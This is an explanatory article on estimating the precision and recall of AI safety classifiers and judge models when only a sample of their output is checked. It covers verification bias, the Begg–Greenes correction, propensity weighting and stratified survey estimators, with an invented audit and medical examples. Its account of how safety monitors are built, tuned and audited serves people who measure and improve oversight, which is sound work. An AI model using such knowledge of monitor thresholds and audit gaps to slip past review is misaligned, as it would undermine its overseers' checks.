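# Estimating the precision and recall of AI safety classifiers when only part of their output is checked

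## What do precision and recall measure in a safety classifier?

A safety classifier automatically labels content, or the behaviour of an AI model, as harmful or harmless. Social media platforms run safety classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares its classifier for nuclear weapons queries to an email spam filter. Some safety classifiers are small models that do nothing else. Others are general language models that read a conversation, check it against a written policy and label it. Engineers usually call these judges.

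A company may also chain several classifiers together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes one example. A fast classifier first picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then reads those conversations and blocks any response that falls into a high-risk category. If an account's activity crosses a set level of risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review.

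Precision and recall are the usual measures of how well a safety classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flagged. In medicine, they are called positive predictive value and sensitivity. Developers need such figures to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's leadership, for example, drew on an internal report about Astra's safeguards before the launch. Errors also affect users, since low precision can mean that chemistry homework gets blocked, and low recall can mean that a person in crisis never gets a helpline number. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but it does not specify which measure to use, as Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy"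 in the Digital Services Act* (2024).

### Why nobody checks everything

Calculating precision and recall exactly would require a person to read every item and decide whether it was harmful, which nobody can do at any real scale. Human moderators often get 10 to 30 seconds per decision, according to Spence and DeMarco (2025) in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. At 30 seconds each, a million posts would take one person more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and chatbot conversations tend to be longer than posts. Large platforms receive far more items than that. Users upload billions of images and videos a day, and moderators see a subset of them, according to Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*.

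The reading also appears to harm the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at one international company. About a quarter scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material every day scored higher for distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. A one-off survey cannot prove that the material caused the distress, but earlier surveys had found the same pattern. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares moderators to red-teamers, who provoke AI models into producing harmful output and then have to document it.

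Privacy also limits the data available for testing. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the nuclear classifier they developed together on hundreds of synthetic prompts, because Anthropic had to protect user data and the agency had to protect classified information. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with a mental health chatbot called Ash, but only de-identified transcripts from users who had opted in.

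In practice, people check part of the output, called the validated subset, and estimate the rest. Each item in the subset gets a reference label, which is the checker's verdict. The analysis treats this label as the truth, even though checkers make mistakes.

### An invented example

Take an invented company whose chatbot handled 1,000,000 conversations last month. Its safety classifier flagged 10,000 of them, each under one category, and left the other 990,000 unflagged. Suppose for a moment that an all-knowing reader could tell which conversations were truly harmful:

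| Group | Conversations | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as self-harm | 6,000 | 5,400 (90%) | 600 |
| Flagged as weapons | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 600 |
| Flagged as fraud | 3,000 | 2,100 (70%) | 900 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,980 (0.2%) | 988,020 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,880 | 990,120 |

Each conversation has one of four outcomes. A true positive is harmful and flagged (7,900 here). A false positive is harmless but flagged (2,100). A false negative, or miss, is harmful but unflagged (1,980). A true negative is harmless and unflagged (988,020). For simplicity, a flag counts as correct if the conversation is harmful, even if the category is wrong.

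The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = true positives / all flagged = 7,900 / 10,000 = 79%
- Recall = true positives / all truly harmful = 7,900 / 9,880 = 80%
- Specificity (the share of truly harmless items labelled harmless) = 988,020 / 990,120 = 99.8%
- Prevalence (the share of all items that are truly harmful) = 9,880 / 1,000,000 = about 1%

Precision and recall have the same numerator, but recall is much harder to measure. Precision can be measured by checking only the flagged conversations, which are few and easy to find. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many conversations the classifier missed, and these are scattered among 990,000 unflagged conversations at a rate of one in 500.

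The overall precision of 79% also combines categories with very different precision. Self-harm flags are numerous and mostly right, so they raise the average, but most users flagged for weapons are innocent. Precision can vary even more in real classifiers. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) covers a classifier that sorts reports of security incidents involving language models. The classifier's precision ranged from 93% in its best category to 13% in its worst.

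### Why accuracy misleads when harm is rare

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labelled correctly. The invented company's classifier has an accuracy of (7,900 + 988,020) / 1,000,000, or 99.6%, compared with a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%. A classifier that flagged nothing would still have an accuracy of 99.0%, because 990,120 of the conversations are harmless. If the company's classifier made half as many correct flags and the same number of false ones, its recall would drop to 40%, but its accuracy would only drop to 99.2%.

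Wei and colleagues showed the effect on real text. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified about 94% correctly.

Accuracy can even rise while the measure a company cares about falls. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with classifiers that answer straight away. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy. But when the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged, or 1 minus specificity) was held to 1%, one fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

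At the invented company, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 9,900 false flags, slightly more than the number of harmful conversations in the whole million. Even a classifier that caught every harmful conversation would then have a precision of only about 50%.

### Precision changes with prevalence

The arithmetic behind that last figure is general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

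The numerator is the rate of correct flags, and the second term of the denominator is the rate of false flags. As harmful conversations become rarer, the rate of correct flags falls while the rate of false flags hardly changes, so precision falls. If harmful conversations at the invented company were a tenth as common, and recall and specificity stayed the same, precision would fall from 79% to about 27%.

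OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) illustrates this with a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The messages OpenAI wants to detect are also rare. It estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, about a twentieth of the rate of harm in the invented example. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this came to 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

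For this reason, precision on a test set can be very different from precision in use. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports on a safety classifier tested on 5,761 harmful items and 600 harmless ones. The classifier flagged 4,442 of the harmful items and 62 of the harmless ones, or about 10%. Its precision was 98.6%, mostly because harmful items outnumbered harmless ones by nearly ten to one. At the invented company, the same recall (77.1%) and false positive rate would produce roughly 102,000 false flags and 7,600 correct ones, for a precision of about 7%. The real figure might well be higher, because everyday chat is probably easier to recognize as harmless than the harmless items in a benchmark.

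The same caution applies to Anthropic's nuclear classifier. On synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, a far larger share than in real traffic. Once deployed, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East.

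### The threshold trades one measure for the other

Most safety classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag whatever scores above a decision threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, provided that items with higher scores are more often harmful.

Suppose the invented company raised its threshold and lost its 3,000 lowest-scoring flags, of which 1,200 were correct. It would keep 6,700 correct flags out of 7,000, so precision would rise to 96% and recall would fall to 68%. If it instead lowered the threshold and gained 5,000 flags, of which 600 were correct, recall would rise to 86% and precision would fall to 57%. The classifier is the same in all these cases, so a precision figure is close to useless without the recall at the same threshold.

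The best threshold depends on what happens after the classifier flags something. For ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user, OpenAI chose a threshold at which its fast first classifier would catch at least 95% of biology-related content. Measured recall was 96.0% and precision was 73.7%, so about a quarter of what the classifier passed on was unrelated to biology. These false positives are fairly minor errors, because their only consequence is that a second model reads the conversation. A miss is more serious because the second model never checks the conversation. The second model's own errors affect users. It had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. Stamatis and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the Ash chatbot, where a first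 stage tuned for recall is followed by a slower language model that prioritizes precision.

Many developers use a threshold of 0.5, which is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages and cultures, tests two open safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, across a range of thresholds. Their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds.

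F1 is also a questionable guide because it counts a false flag and a miss equally, however much harm each causes. According to *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the threshold with the best F1 may not be the one that minimises harmful answers at a tolerable rate of refusals. In the same paper's tests, the effect of the threshold varied with the prompts. Few of the harmful prompts in the AdvBench dataset got an answer across a wide range of thresholds, but the share of unsafe prompts in XSTest that got an answer rose substantially as the threshold increased.

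Developers also change thresholds after release. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content it should have blocked got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was retuning the thresholds in response. Precision and recall estimates made before such a change describe the classifier at its old thresholds.

### The audit

The invented company has no all-knowing reader, so it has to audit a sample. It first divides the million conversations into strata. A stratum is a group of items sampled separately, and here there are four: one for each flagged category and one for everything unflagged. Reviewers then check 200 random conversations from each flagged category and 2,000 random conversations from the unflagged pile. Suppose the flagged samples happen to match the true rates exactly:

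| Stratum | Size | Checked | Found harmful | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as self-harm | 6,000 | 200 | 180 | 30 |
| Flagged as weapons | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 5 |
| Flagged as fraud | 3,000 | 200 | 140 | 15 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 495 |

The sampling weight of a checked conversation is the number of conversations it represents, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number checked in that stratum. A checked weapons flag represents 5 conversations, and a checked unflagged conversation represents 495.

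The whole hypothetical audit covers 2,600 conversations, or 0.26% of the total, and takes about 22 hours at 30 seconds each. Most of that time is spent on the unflagged conversations, where harm is rarest. Of the 2,000 unflagged conversations checked, 1,996 turn out to be harmless, and the estimate of how much harm the classifier missed depends on the other four. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), a paper by engineers at the driverless-car company Waymo, describes the same difficulty with driving logs, where finding a few missed events among many correctly ignored ones is challenging and slow.

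## Why does checking mostly flagged items overstate recall?

The simplest way to get recall from the invented company's audit is to pool all 2,600 checked conversations in one table:

| | Found harmful | Found harmless | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 4 | 1,996 | 2,000 |

Reviewers found 404 harmful conversations, and the classifier had flagged 400 of them. Pooling the samples gives an estimated recall of 99%, but the true recall is 80%. The error comes entirely from pooling, because the reviewers made no mistakes and the sample from each stratum matched that stratum's true rate of harm.

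The company checked 6% of its flagged conversations (600 of 10,000) but only 0.2% of its unflagged ones (2,000 of 990,000), so a flagged conversation was about 30 times as likely to be reviewed. Reviewers therefore saw about 6% of the correct flags but only about 0.2% of the misses, and the pooled table overstates recall as a result. The bias depends on the share of each group that was checked, so it arises even though most of the checked conversations were unflagged.

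This error is called verification bias. It arises when the classifier's verdict affects which items people check and the analysis ignores this.

### How large the error is

Let a be the share of flagged items that reviewers check, and b the share of unflagged items. If reviewers pick at random within each group, the pooled figure will on average be close to:

apparent recall = (a × true positives) / (a × true positives + b × false negatives)

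When a and b are equal, they cancel out and the figure is right. When a is larger, the misses count for too little and recall comes out too high. The size of the error is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of harmful items caught for each one missed:

apparent odds = true odds × (a / b)

The invented classifier catches about 4 harmful conversations for each one it misses. Multiplying that by 29.7, the exact ratio of the two checking rates, gives about 119 caught for each one missed among the checked conversations, or an apparent recall of 99%. At the same checking rates, a classifier that caught half of all harmful conversations would have an apparent recall of 97%, and one that caught a fifth would have 88%. If reviewers checked no unflagged items at all, any classifier with at least one correct flag would have an apparent recall of 100%.

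Specificity errs in the opposite direction, because the pooled table contains too many false flags:

apparent specificity = (b × true negatives) / (b × true negatives + a × false positives)

In the audit this comes to 1,996 / 2,196, or 91%, compared with a true specificity of 99.8%. The pooled table therefore makes the classifier look much better at catching harm than it is, and much worse at not flagging harmless conversations.

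Checking can overstate recall even when flagged items are only twice as likely to be checked as unflagged ones. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes a simulated medical test with a true sensitivity (recall) of 60% and a specificity of 90%. People had an 80% chance of being checked if they tested positive and a 40% chance if they tested negative. The formulas above predict an apparent sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 82%. Across 500 simulated studies of 1,000 people each, the uncorrected estimates averaged 75.2% and 81.8%.

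Checking mostly flagged items usually doesn't bias precision. Precision involves only flagged items, so a, the share of them that is checked, cancels out. This holds only if reviewers draw the flagged items at random from the whole pool, which the invented company did not do. It took 200 from each category, so it checked 20% of its weapons flags but only about 3% of its self-harm flags. Because weapons flags are the least reliable and were oversampled, pooled precision is 400 / 600, or 67%, when the true figure is 79%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) reports the same problem in medicine. Positive predictive value is unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but it can be biased if doctors also take other information about the patient into account.

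### The problem in medicine

Medical researchers worked this out in the late 1970s and early 1980s. To evaluate a cheap or gentle test, they compare it with a more definitive one, such as a biopsy or a coronary angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries that requires a catheter). Patients who test positive tend to get the definitive test, and most of the others do not. This is sometimes unavoidable. De Groot and colleagues explain that a surgeon cannot biopsy a tumor that the scan did not show, and that doctors consider it unethical to put low-risk patients through angiography to look for a blood clot in the lung. Human review of AI systems can follow the same pattern. For example, OpenAI's deeper reviews start with accounts that its automated systems have already flagged as risky.

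A study of heart scans produced figures much like those of the invented audit. *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction in assessing the accuracy* (Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues, 1996) covered 2,688 patients who had thallium scans, 471 of whom went on to have an angiogram within 90 days. Among those 471, the scan had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 14%. After correction for verification bias, sensitivity fell to 82% and specificity rose to 59%. The uncorrected figures would suggest that the scan almost never misses heart disease but is almost useless for confirming it, because 86% of people without the disease would also test positive.

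*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives an even more lopsided example. In a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed, pain in the lower right abdomen was 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis. Both figures mostly reflect how surgeons choose their patients. Surgeons rarely operate on a child without that pain, so nearly all the children had it, whether or not their appendix turned out to be inflamed.

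*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had this problem, called verification bias, without their authors recognizing it. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the total numbers of flagged and unflagged items, which the pooled table omits. Alonzo (2014) derives the correction from Bayes' rule in *Verification Bias*. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flagged, which is hard to measure directly when most of the checked items were flagged. But the checked items alone are enough to estimate the share of harmful items within the flagged group and within the unflagged group. Combining these two shares with the total sizes of the groups gives an estimate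 of recall.

For the invented audit, the steps are:

1. Find the share of checked items that were harmful in each group. This is 400 / 600, or 66.7%, for flagged conversations and 4 / 2,000, or 0.2%, for unflagged ones.
2. Apply each share to the unchecked items in the same group. Of the 9,400 unchecked flagged conversations, about 6,267 should be harmful. Of the 988,000 unchecked unflagged conversations, about 1,976 should be.
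3. Add the harmful conversations that reviewers actually found. This gives 6,667 correct flags and 1,980 misses.
4. Compute recall as usual: 6,667 / (6,667 + 1,980) = 77%.

The same steps give a specificity of 99.7%. Both figures are now close to the true values, and the company did not have to check any more conversations.

The corrected recall is still 3 points below the true recall of 80%, for the same reason that pooled precision was wrong. The reviewers oversampled weapons flags, so the 66.7% used in the first step is too low for flagged conversations as a whole. If they had drawn 600 flags at random from all 10,000, they would have expected to find 474 harmful ones, or 79%, and the correction would have given exactly 80%. Correcting each category separately also removes the error.

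An estimate based on only four misses is also unstable, as Cronin and Vickers show in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008).

### The assumption behind it

The correction assumes that the checked items in each group, flagged or unflagged, are typical of the unchecked ones. This means that within each group, harmful and harmless items are equally likely to be checked. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", even though it allows flagged items to be checked far more often than unflagged ones.

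Drawing items at random within each group guarantees this, so the correction works well on the company's unflagged conversations. But in practice, many checks start with a complaint or a suspicion rather than a random draw.

Suppose the company had instead checked the 2,000 unflagged conversations that drew complaints from users or their families. People often complain because something went wrong, so reviewers might find 200 harmful conversations instead of 4. Applying the correction would mean treating 10% of all 990,000 unflagged conversations as harmful. The estimated number of misses would be 99,000 instead of 1,980, and the estimated recall would be 6%.

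Complaints can also bias the estimate in the other direction. A user who got help building a weapon has no reason to complain. If most of the missed harm were like this, the 2,000 complaints might be mainly about rude or useless answers, with only one harmful conversation among them. The correction would then give an estimate of 495 misses and a recall of 93%. Checking only the flags that users appeal causes a similar problem, because people are probably more likely to appeal when the flag was wrong.

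Something like the first case may have happened in a study of emergency patients with chest pain, which Alonzo uses to illustrate the correction. The test was a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under strain:

| Test result | Patients | Had an angiogram | Had coronary disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 50 | 43 |
| Negative | 407 | 28 | 15 |

Among the patients who had angiograms, sensitivity was 43 / 58, or 74%. The Begg–Greenes correction lowers it to 24%. The correction assumes that 54% of all the patients who tested negative had significant coronary disease, because 15 of the 28 who had an angiogram did. But doctors sent only 7% of the patients who tested negative for an angiogram, and presumably chose the ones they were most worried about. If so, the disease was less common among the other 379, and the true sensitivity was higher than 24%.

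We can't tell from these numbers how much higher. Kosinski and Barnhart proposed calculating every result that the unchecked patients could produce. Here, sensitivity could range from 10%, if all the unchecked patients with negative tests had the disease and none of those with positive tests did, to 83%, if the opposite were true.

In a prostate cancer study, a single suspicious case could have greatly changed the corrected estimate. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound and a blood test. The study offered a biopsy to anyone with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The Begg–Greenes correction therefore used his result alone to estimate how many of the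 other 220 had significant cancer. His biopsy evidently found none, since the estimated number of cancers in the whole study rose only from 16 to 18. If it had found significant cancer, the correction would have assigned cancer to all 220.

### Can anyone test the assumption?

An audit's own data can't show whether the checked items are representative of the unchecked ones, as de Groot and colleagues point out, because nobody knows which unchecked items are harmful. The next best option is to compare the two groups on whatever the records show. Kassam-Adams, Marsac and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health*, did this with 290 injured children. They planned to follow up all 85 children whom a screening test had rated at risk of lasting distress, but only the first 92 of those it had rated low-risk. The low-risk children they included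 did not differ from the other low-risk children in age, gender, ethnicity, type of injury or early symptoms. That makes a correction for the children left out more believable, although the two groups could still have differed in ways nobody recorded.

The company could also assume a particular amount of bias and correct for it. In the first complaint example, harmful unflagged conversations were about 55 times more likely to be checked than harmless ones. A method Zhou published in 1993 can use this ratio to recover the correct recall. But Alonzo notes that the ratio is usually unknown, and the company could not calculate it without already knowing how many harmful conversations it had missed. It can instead try a range of plausible ratios and see how much its recall estimate changes.

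### Repair by propensity scores

If the company knows why conversations were checked, it can estimate recall better by using propensity scores. A propensity score is the modelled probability that an item gets checked, given the information recorded about it. For a conversation, that information might include the flag, the category, the classifier's score and whether anyone complained. The company fits a model, often a logistic regression, to predict which conversations reviewers checked. It then weights each checked conversation by 1 divided by its propensity score, so a checked conversation that had a 1% chance of being checked counts as 100 conversations, and computes recall from the weighted counts.

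If the model uses only the flag, this gives the same answer as Begg–Greenes. Arifin and Yusof tried both methods on data from 900 women who had a breast examination that shines light through the tissue. Only 88 had a biopsy. The uncorrected estimate of sensitivity was 78.8%, and both lowered it to 29.2%.

The advantage appears when conversations are also checked for other reasons. Suppose the company checks all 2,000 unflagged conversations that drew complaints, and also 2,000 random ones from the remaining 988,000. The conversations with complaints were certain to be checked, so each has a weight of 1. Each random one has a weight of 494 (988,000 / 2,000). The 200 harmful conversations found through complaints now count as 200 misses rather than being scaled up to 99,000, and the random sample is used to estimate the misses among the other 988,000.

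A propensity model can fail if it leaves out something that affected which conversations got checked. Moderators might escalate a conversation on a hunch that they never write down. The model would then give the same score to two conversations that look identical in the records, even though the harmful one was more likely to be checked. Alonzo therefore advises researchers to record every factor that may affect the decision to check. For the company, that would mean logging why each conversation reached a reviewer.

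The model can also have the right information and use it badly, for instance by assuming that the chance of a check rises steadily with the classifier's score when it actually jumps at the threshold. "Doubly robust" methods offer some protection against this. They add a second model, which predicts how likely each conversation is to be harmful. For unchecked conversations, the estimate of harm is simply that prediction. For checked ones, it is:

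predicted harm + (verdict − predicted harm) / propensity score

The verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the harm model is right, its errors average out to zero, so wrong weights introduce little error. If the propensity model is right, the weighted errors cancel out the harm model's mistakes. Alonzo recommends this approach because only one of the two models has to be correct. It does not correct for the unrecorded hunch, because neither model includes it.

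Weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody checks. If the company reads only the unflagged conversations that draw complaints, every other unflagged conversation has a propensity score of zero, so its weight, 1 divided by that score, is undefined. A harm model could still produce predictions for those 988,000 conversations, but it would have been trained only on conversations that someone complained about.

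## How are precision and recall calculated from a sample stratified by category?

A company needs propensity scores when it doesn't know each conversation's chance of selection, but it knows these chances exactly if it draws its own random samples. The invented company drew a fixed number of conversations from each of its four strata, so it can estimate precision and recall by multiplying, adding and dividing.

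### The calculation

1. List the strata, making sure that every conversation belongs to exactly one.
2. Record the size of each stratum and the number of conversations that reviewers checked.
3. Divide the size by the number checked to get the sampling weight.
4. Multiply the number of harmful conversations found in each stratum by the weight.
5. Add up the results for the flagged strata to estimate the correct flags. The result for the unflagged stratum estimates the misses.
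6. Divide the correct flags by all flags to get precision, and by the correct flags plus the misses to get recall.

| Stratum | Found harmful | Sampling weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as self-harm | 180 | 30 | 5,400 |
| Flagged as weapons | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Flagged as fraud | 140 | 15 | 2,100 |
| Unflagged | 4 | 495 | 1,980 |

The first three rows add up to 7,900 correct flags, and the last gives 1,980 misses. Precision is 7,900 / 10,000, or 79%, and recall is 7,900 / 9,880, or 80%. Both match the true values, but estimates from a real audit would usually differ from them.

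Both measures are ratios of weighted totals:

precision = total weight of flagged items found harmful / total weight of all checked flagged items

recall = total weight of flagged items found harmful / total weight of all items found harmful

Specificity is calculated the same way, using the weights of harmless items. If all the flagged conversations formed a single stratum, the recall formula would be the Begg–Greenes correction from medicine. When lawyers search millions of documents, they use the same formula to estimate what share of the relevant ones they found. They sample the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately, as Webber (2012) describes in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*.

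Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, compared weighted estimates with known population values. They treated 116,761 survey respondents as a complete population and drew 500 stratified samples of 10,000, in which older people were overrepresented. They used 80% of each sample to train models to predict illegal drug use, and the rest to test them. The logistic regression models had an average recall of 47.7% in the whole population. The weighted estimates averaged 47.8%, and the unweighted ones 42.6%. For random forest models, the weighted estimates averaged 44.4%, compared with 46.0% in the population. The population figure was probably higher because it included the records used to train the models, and models tend to do better on data they have already seen.

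### Why the weights work

As with propensity scores, each weight is 1 divided by the item's chance of selection, which is 1 in 5 for a weapons flag. Statisticians call a total calculated with these weights the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the two people who published it in 1952.

Each conversation's weight cancels out its chance of selection. If the company repeated the audit many times, a given harmful conversation among the weapons flags would be in the sample one time in five. It would add 5 to the estimated total when sampled and nothing otherwise, so on average it would add 1, which is what it contributes to the true total. The same holds for every harmful conversation in every stratum, so the estimated total is right on average, or "unbiased", although the estimate from any single audit can be well off.

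This argument holds however good or bad the classifier is. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove a strong version of the result for language models that label comments as toxic. Their audit uses a model's scores to decide which comments people label. As long as the auditors know the selection probabilities, their estimate of any weighted sum of the human labels is unbiased, even if the scores were chosen with knowledge of those labels to mislead the audit. This guarantee doesn't directly cover recall, which is a ratio of two such sums.

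The method requires every item to have a nonzero chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest arranges this for tens of millions of posts a day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This share measures prevalence, not recall, but the weighting is the same. Posts with many views and high risk scores are more likely to be sampled, and the estimate corrects for this by dividing by each post's chance of selection. Pinterest gives new posts without a risk score a typical one so that they can still be selected. In a simulation, making the risk scores much less informative widened the confidence interval by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

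When a sample is drawn in two stages, a conversation's overall chance of selection is the product of its chances at each stage. If experts re-examined a random 50 of the 200 checked self-harm flags, each expert verdict would represent 30 × 4 = 120 conversations.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives a total, which the company has to divide by the number of items to get a share. It can divide by the true number, if it knows it, or by the sum of the checked items' weights, which estimates that number. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the Hájek estimator.

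In the invented audit, the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators give the same answer. The weights add up to 200 × 30 + 200 × 5 + 200 × 15 + 2,000 × 495 = 1,000,000, which is the number of conversations. The estimators can differ when the sample size is left to chance. Suppose the company's software instead gave each of the 6,000 self-harm flags a separate 1 in 30 chance of selection. It would pick 200 on average but might pick 230, of which 207 were harmful. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator would then give 207 × 30 = 6,210 harmful conversations out of 6,000, an impossible precision of 103.5%. The Hájek estimator would divide 6,210 by 230 × 30 = 6,900 and get 90%.

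*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) has a more extreme example, in which one of ten items has a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection. If that item is selected, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average jumps from 0.8 to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate changes much less because the item's huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

The Hájek estimator usually varies less from sample to sample than Horvitz–Thompson, though *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that this isn't always true. However, the Hájek estimator is biased. According to *Worth Weighting?* (2017), the bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size and is usually negligible, but it can be large if the weights are strongly related to what is being measured. Safety audits are at some risk of this, since the unflagged items have by far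 the largest weights and are the least likely to be harmful.

The choice also matters when reviewers can't reach a verdict. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) used software that flagged 510 people in a face recognition test as also appearing in a training dataset. The researchers sorted the flags into six bands by similarity score, sampled 100 flags and compared the photos. They left out 42 cases in which the training image had no usable face. They multiplied the share confirmed in each band by the number of flags in that band, added the results and divided by 510, which gave a precision of 69.2%.

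Leaving out the 42 cases is equivalent to using the Hájek estimator within each band, because the remaining cases take over their weight. This assumes that the flags nobody could judge were right as often as the others. Keeping the original weights and counting the 42 as wrong would lower precision to about 51%. The true precision could well be closer to 51%, since 37 of the 42 came from the two bands with the lowest similarity scores, and many of the training images were blank or badly blurred.

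Recall always takes the Hájek form because its denominator is the number of harmful conversations, which the company doesn't know and has to estimate from the weights. As a result, only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Doubling every weight would double the estimated numbers of correct flags and misses, so recall would stay at 80%.

### Why recall is slightly biased

The estimates of correct flags and misses are both unbiased, but the recall calculated from them is biased. Underestimating the number of misses raises recall more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers recall. If reviewers had found two misses instead of four, estimated recall would have been 89%, or 9 points too high. If they had found six, it would have been 73%, or 7 points too low. Because these errors don't cancel out, the average estimate over many audits would be nearly 81%, compared with a true recall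 of 80%.

That bias is small compared with the other uncertainty in the audit, but it grows quickly as the sample shrinks. If reviewers had checked only 200 unflagged conversations, they would have found no misses in about two thirds of audits and reported a recall of 100%. The average estimate would have been about 86%. In a similar example from Webber, with 100 documents checked from each of two groups, true recall was 25% but the estimates averaged 31%. Webber also warns that the bias gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to check less, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a miss.

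The company's precision estimate doesn't have this problem. Its denominator is the 10,000 flags, which the company can simply count.

### The variance

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the company repeated the audit with new random samples. It is the square root of the variance. For a stratum of N conversations, of which reviewers check n and find a share p harmful, the variance of the estimated number of harmful conversations is:

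N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

The term (1 − n/N) reduces the variance as reviewers check more of the stratum, and it reaches zero when they have checked everything. Because the company samples each stratum separately, it can add the variances. The estimate of 7,900 correct flags has a standard error of 160. The estimate of 1,980 misses has a standard error of 988, about half the estimate.

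The standard error of precision is 160 / 10,000, or 1.6 percentage points. Recall is harder because the numerator and denominator are both estimates, and the correct flags appear in both. The usual solution is Taylor linearisation, which replaces the curved relationship between recall and the two totals with a straight-line approximation around the estimate. If T is the estimated number of correct flags, M the estimated number of misses and R the estimated recall:

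variance of recall ≈ [(1 − R)² × variance of T + R² × variance of M] / (T + M)²

For the invented audit, this gives a standard error of 8.0 points for recall. The misses account for 99.8% of the variance, so the standard error would still be 8.0 points even if reviewers read all 10,000 flagged conversations.

The company can get the same result with a method that also works for more complicated samples. *Inference with weights* explains that the variance of a Hájek estimator has the same form as the variance of a Horvitz–Thompson total, but is calculated from residuals. For recall, a harmless conversation has a residual of 0. A harmful one has a residual of 1 − R, or 0.2, if the classifier caught it, and −R, or −0.8, if the classifier missed it. The company would calculate the variance of the weighted total of these residuals and divide it by the square of the estimated number of harmful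 conversations. Dobi and colleagues use the same method for prevalence.

Free software can do these calculations. Wadekar and Reiter used the "survey" package for the R programming language. R-universe's *CompareTests* page describes another R package, written for medical tests, that uses weights to estimate sensitivity, specificity and predictive values from a stratified sample.

### The bootstrap

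The bootstrap avoids the algebra by simulating repeated audits. A computer draws a new sample from the conversations reviewers have already checked, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates recall and repeats the process several thousand times. The spread of the results shows roughly how uncertain the original estimate is.

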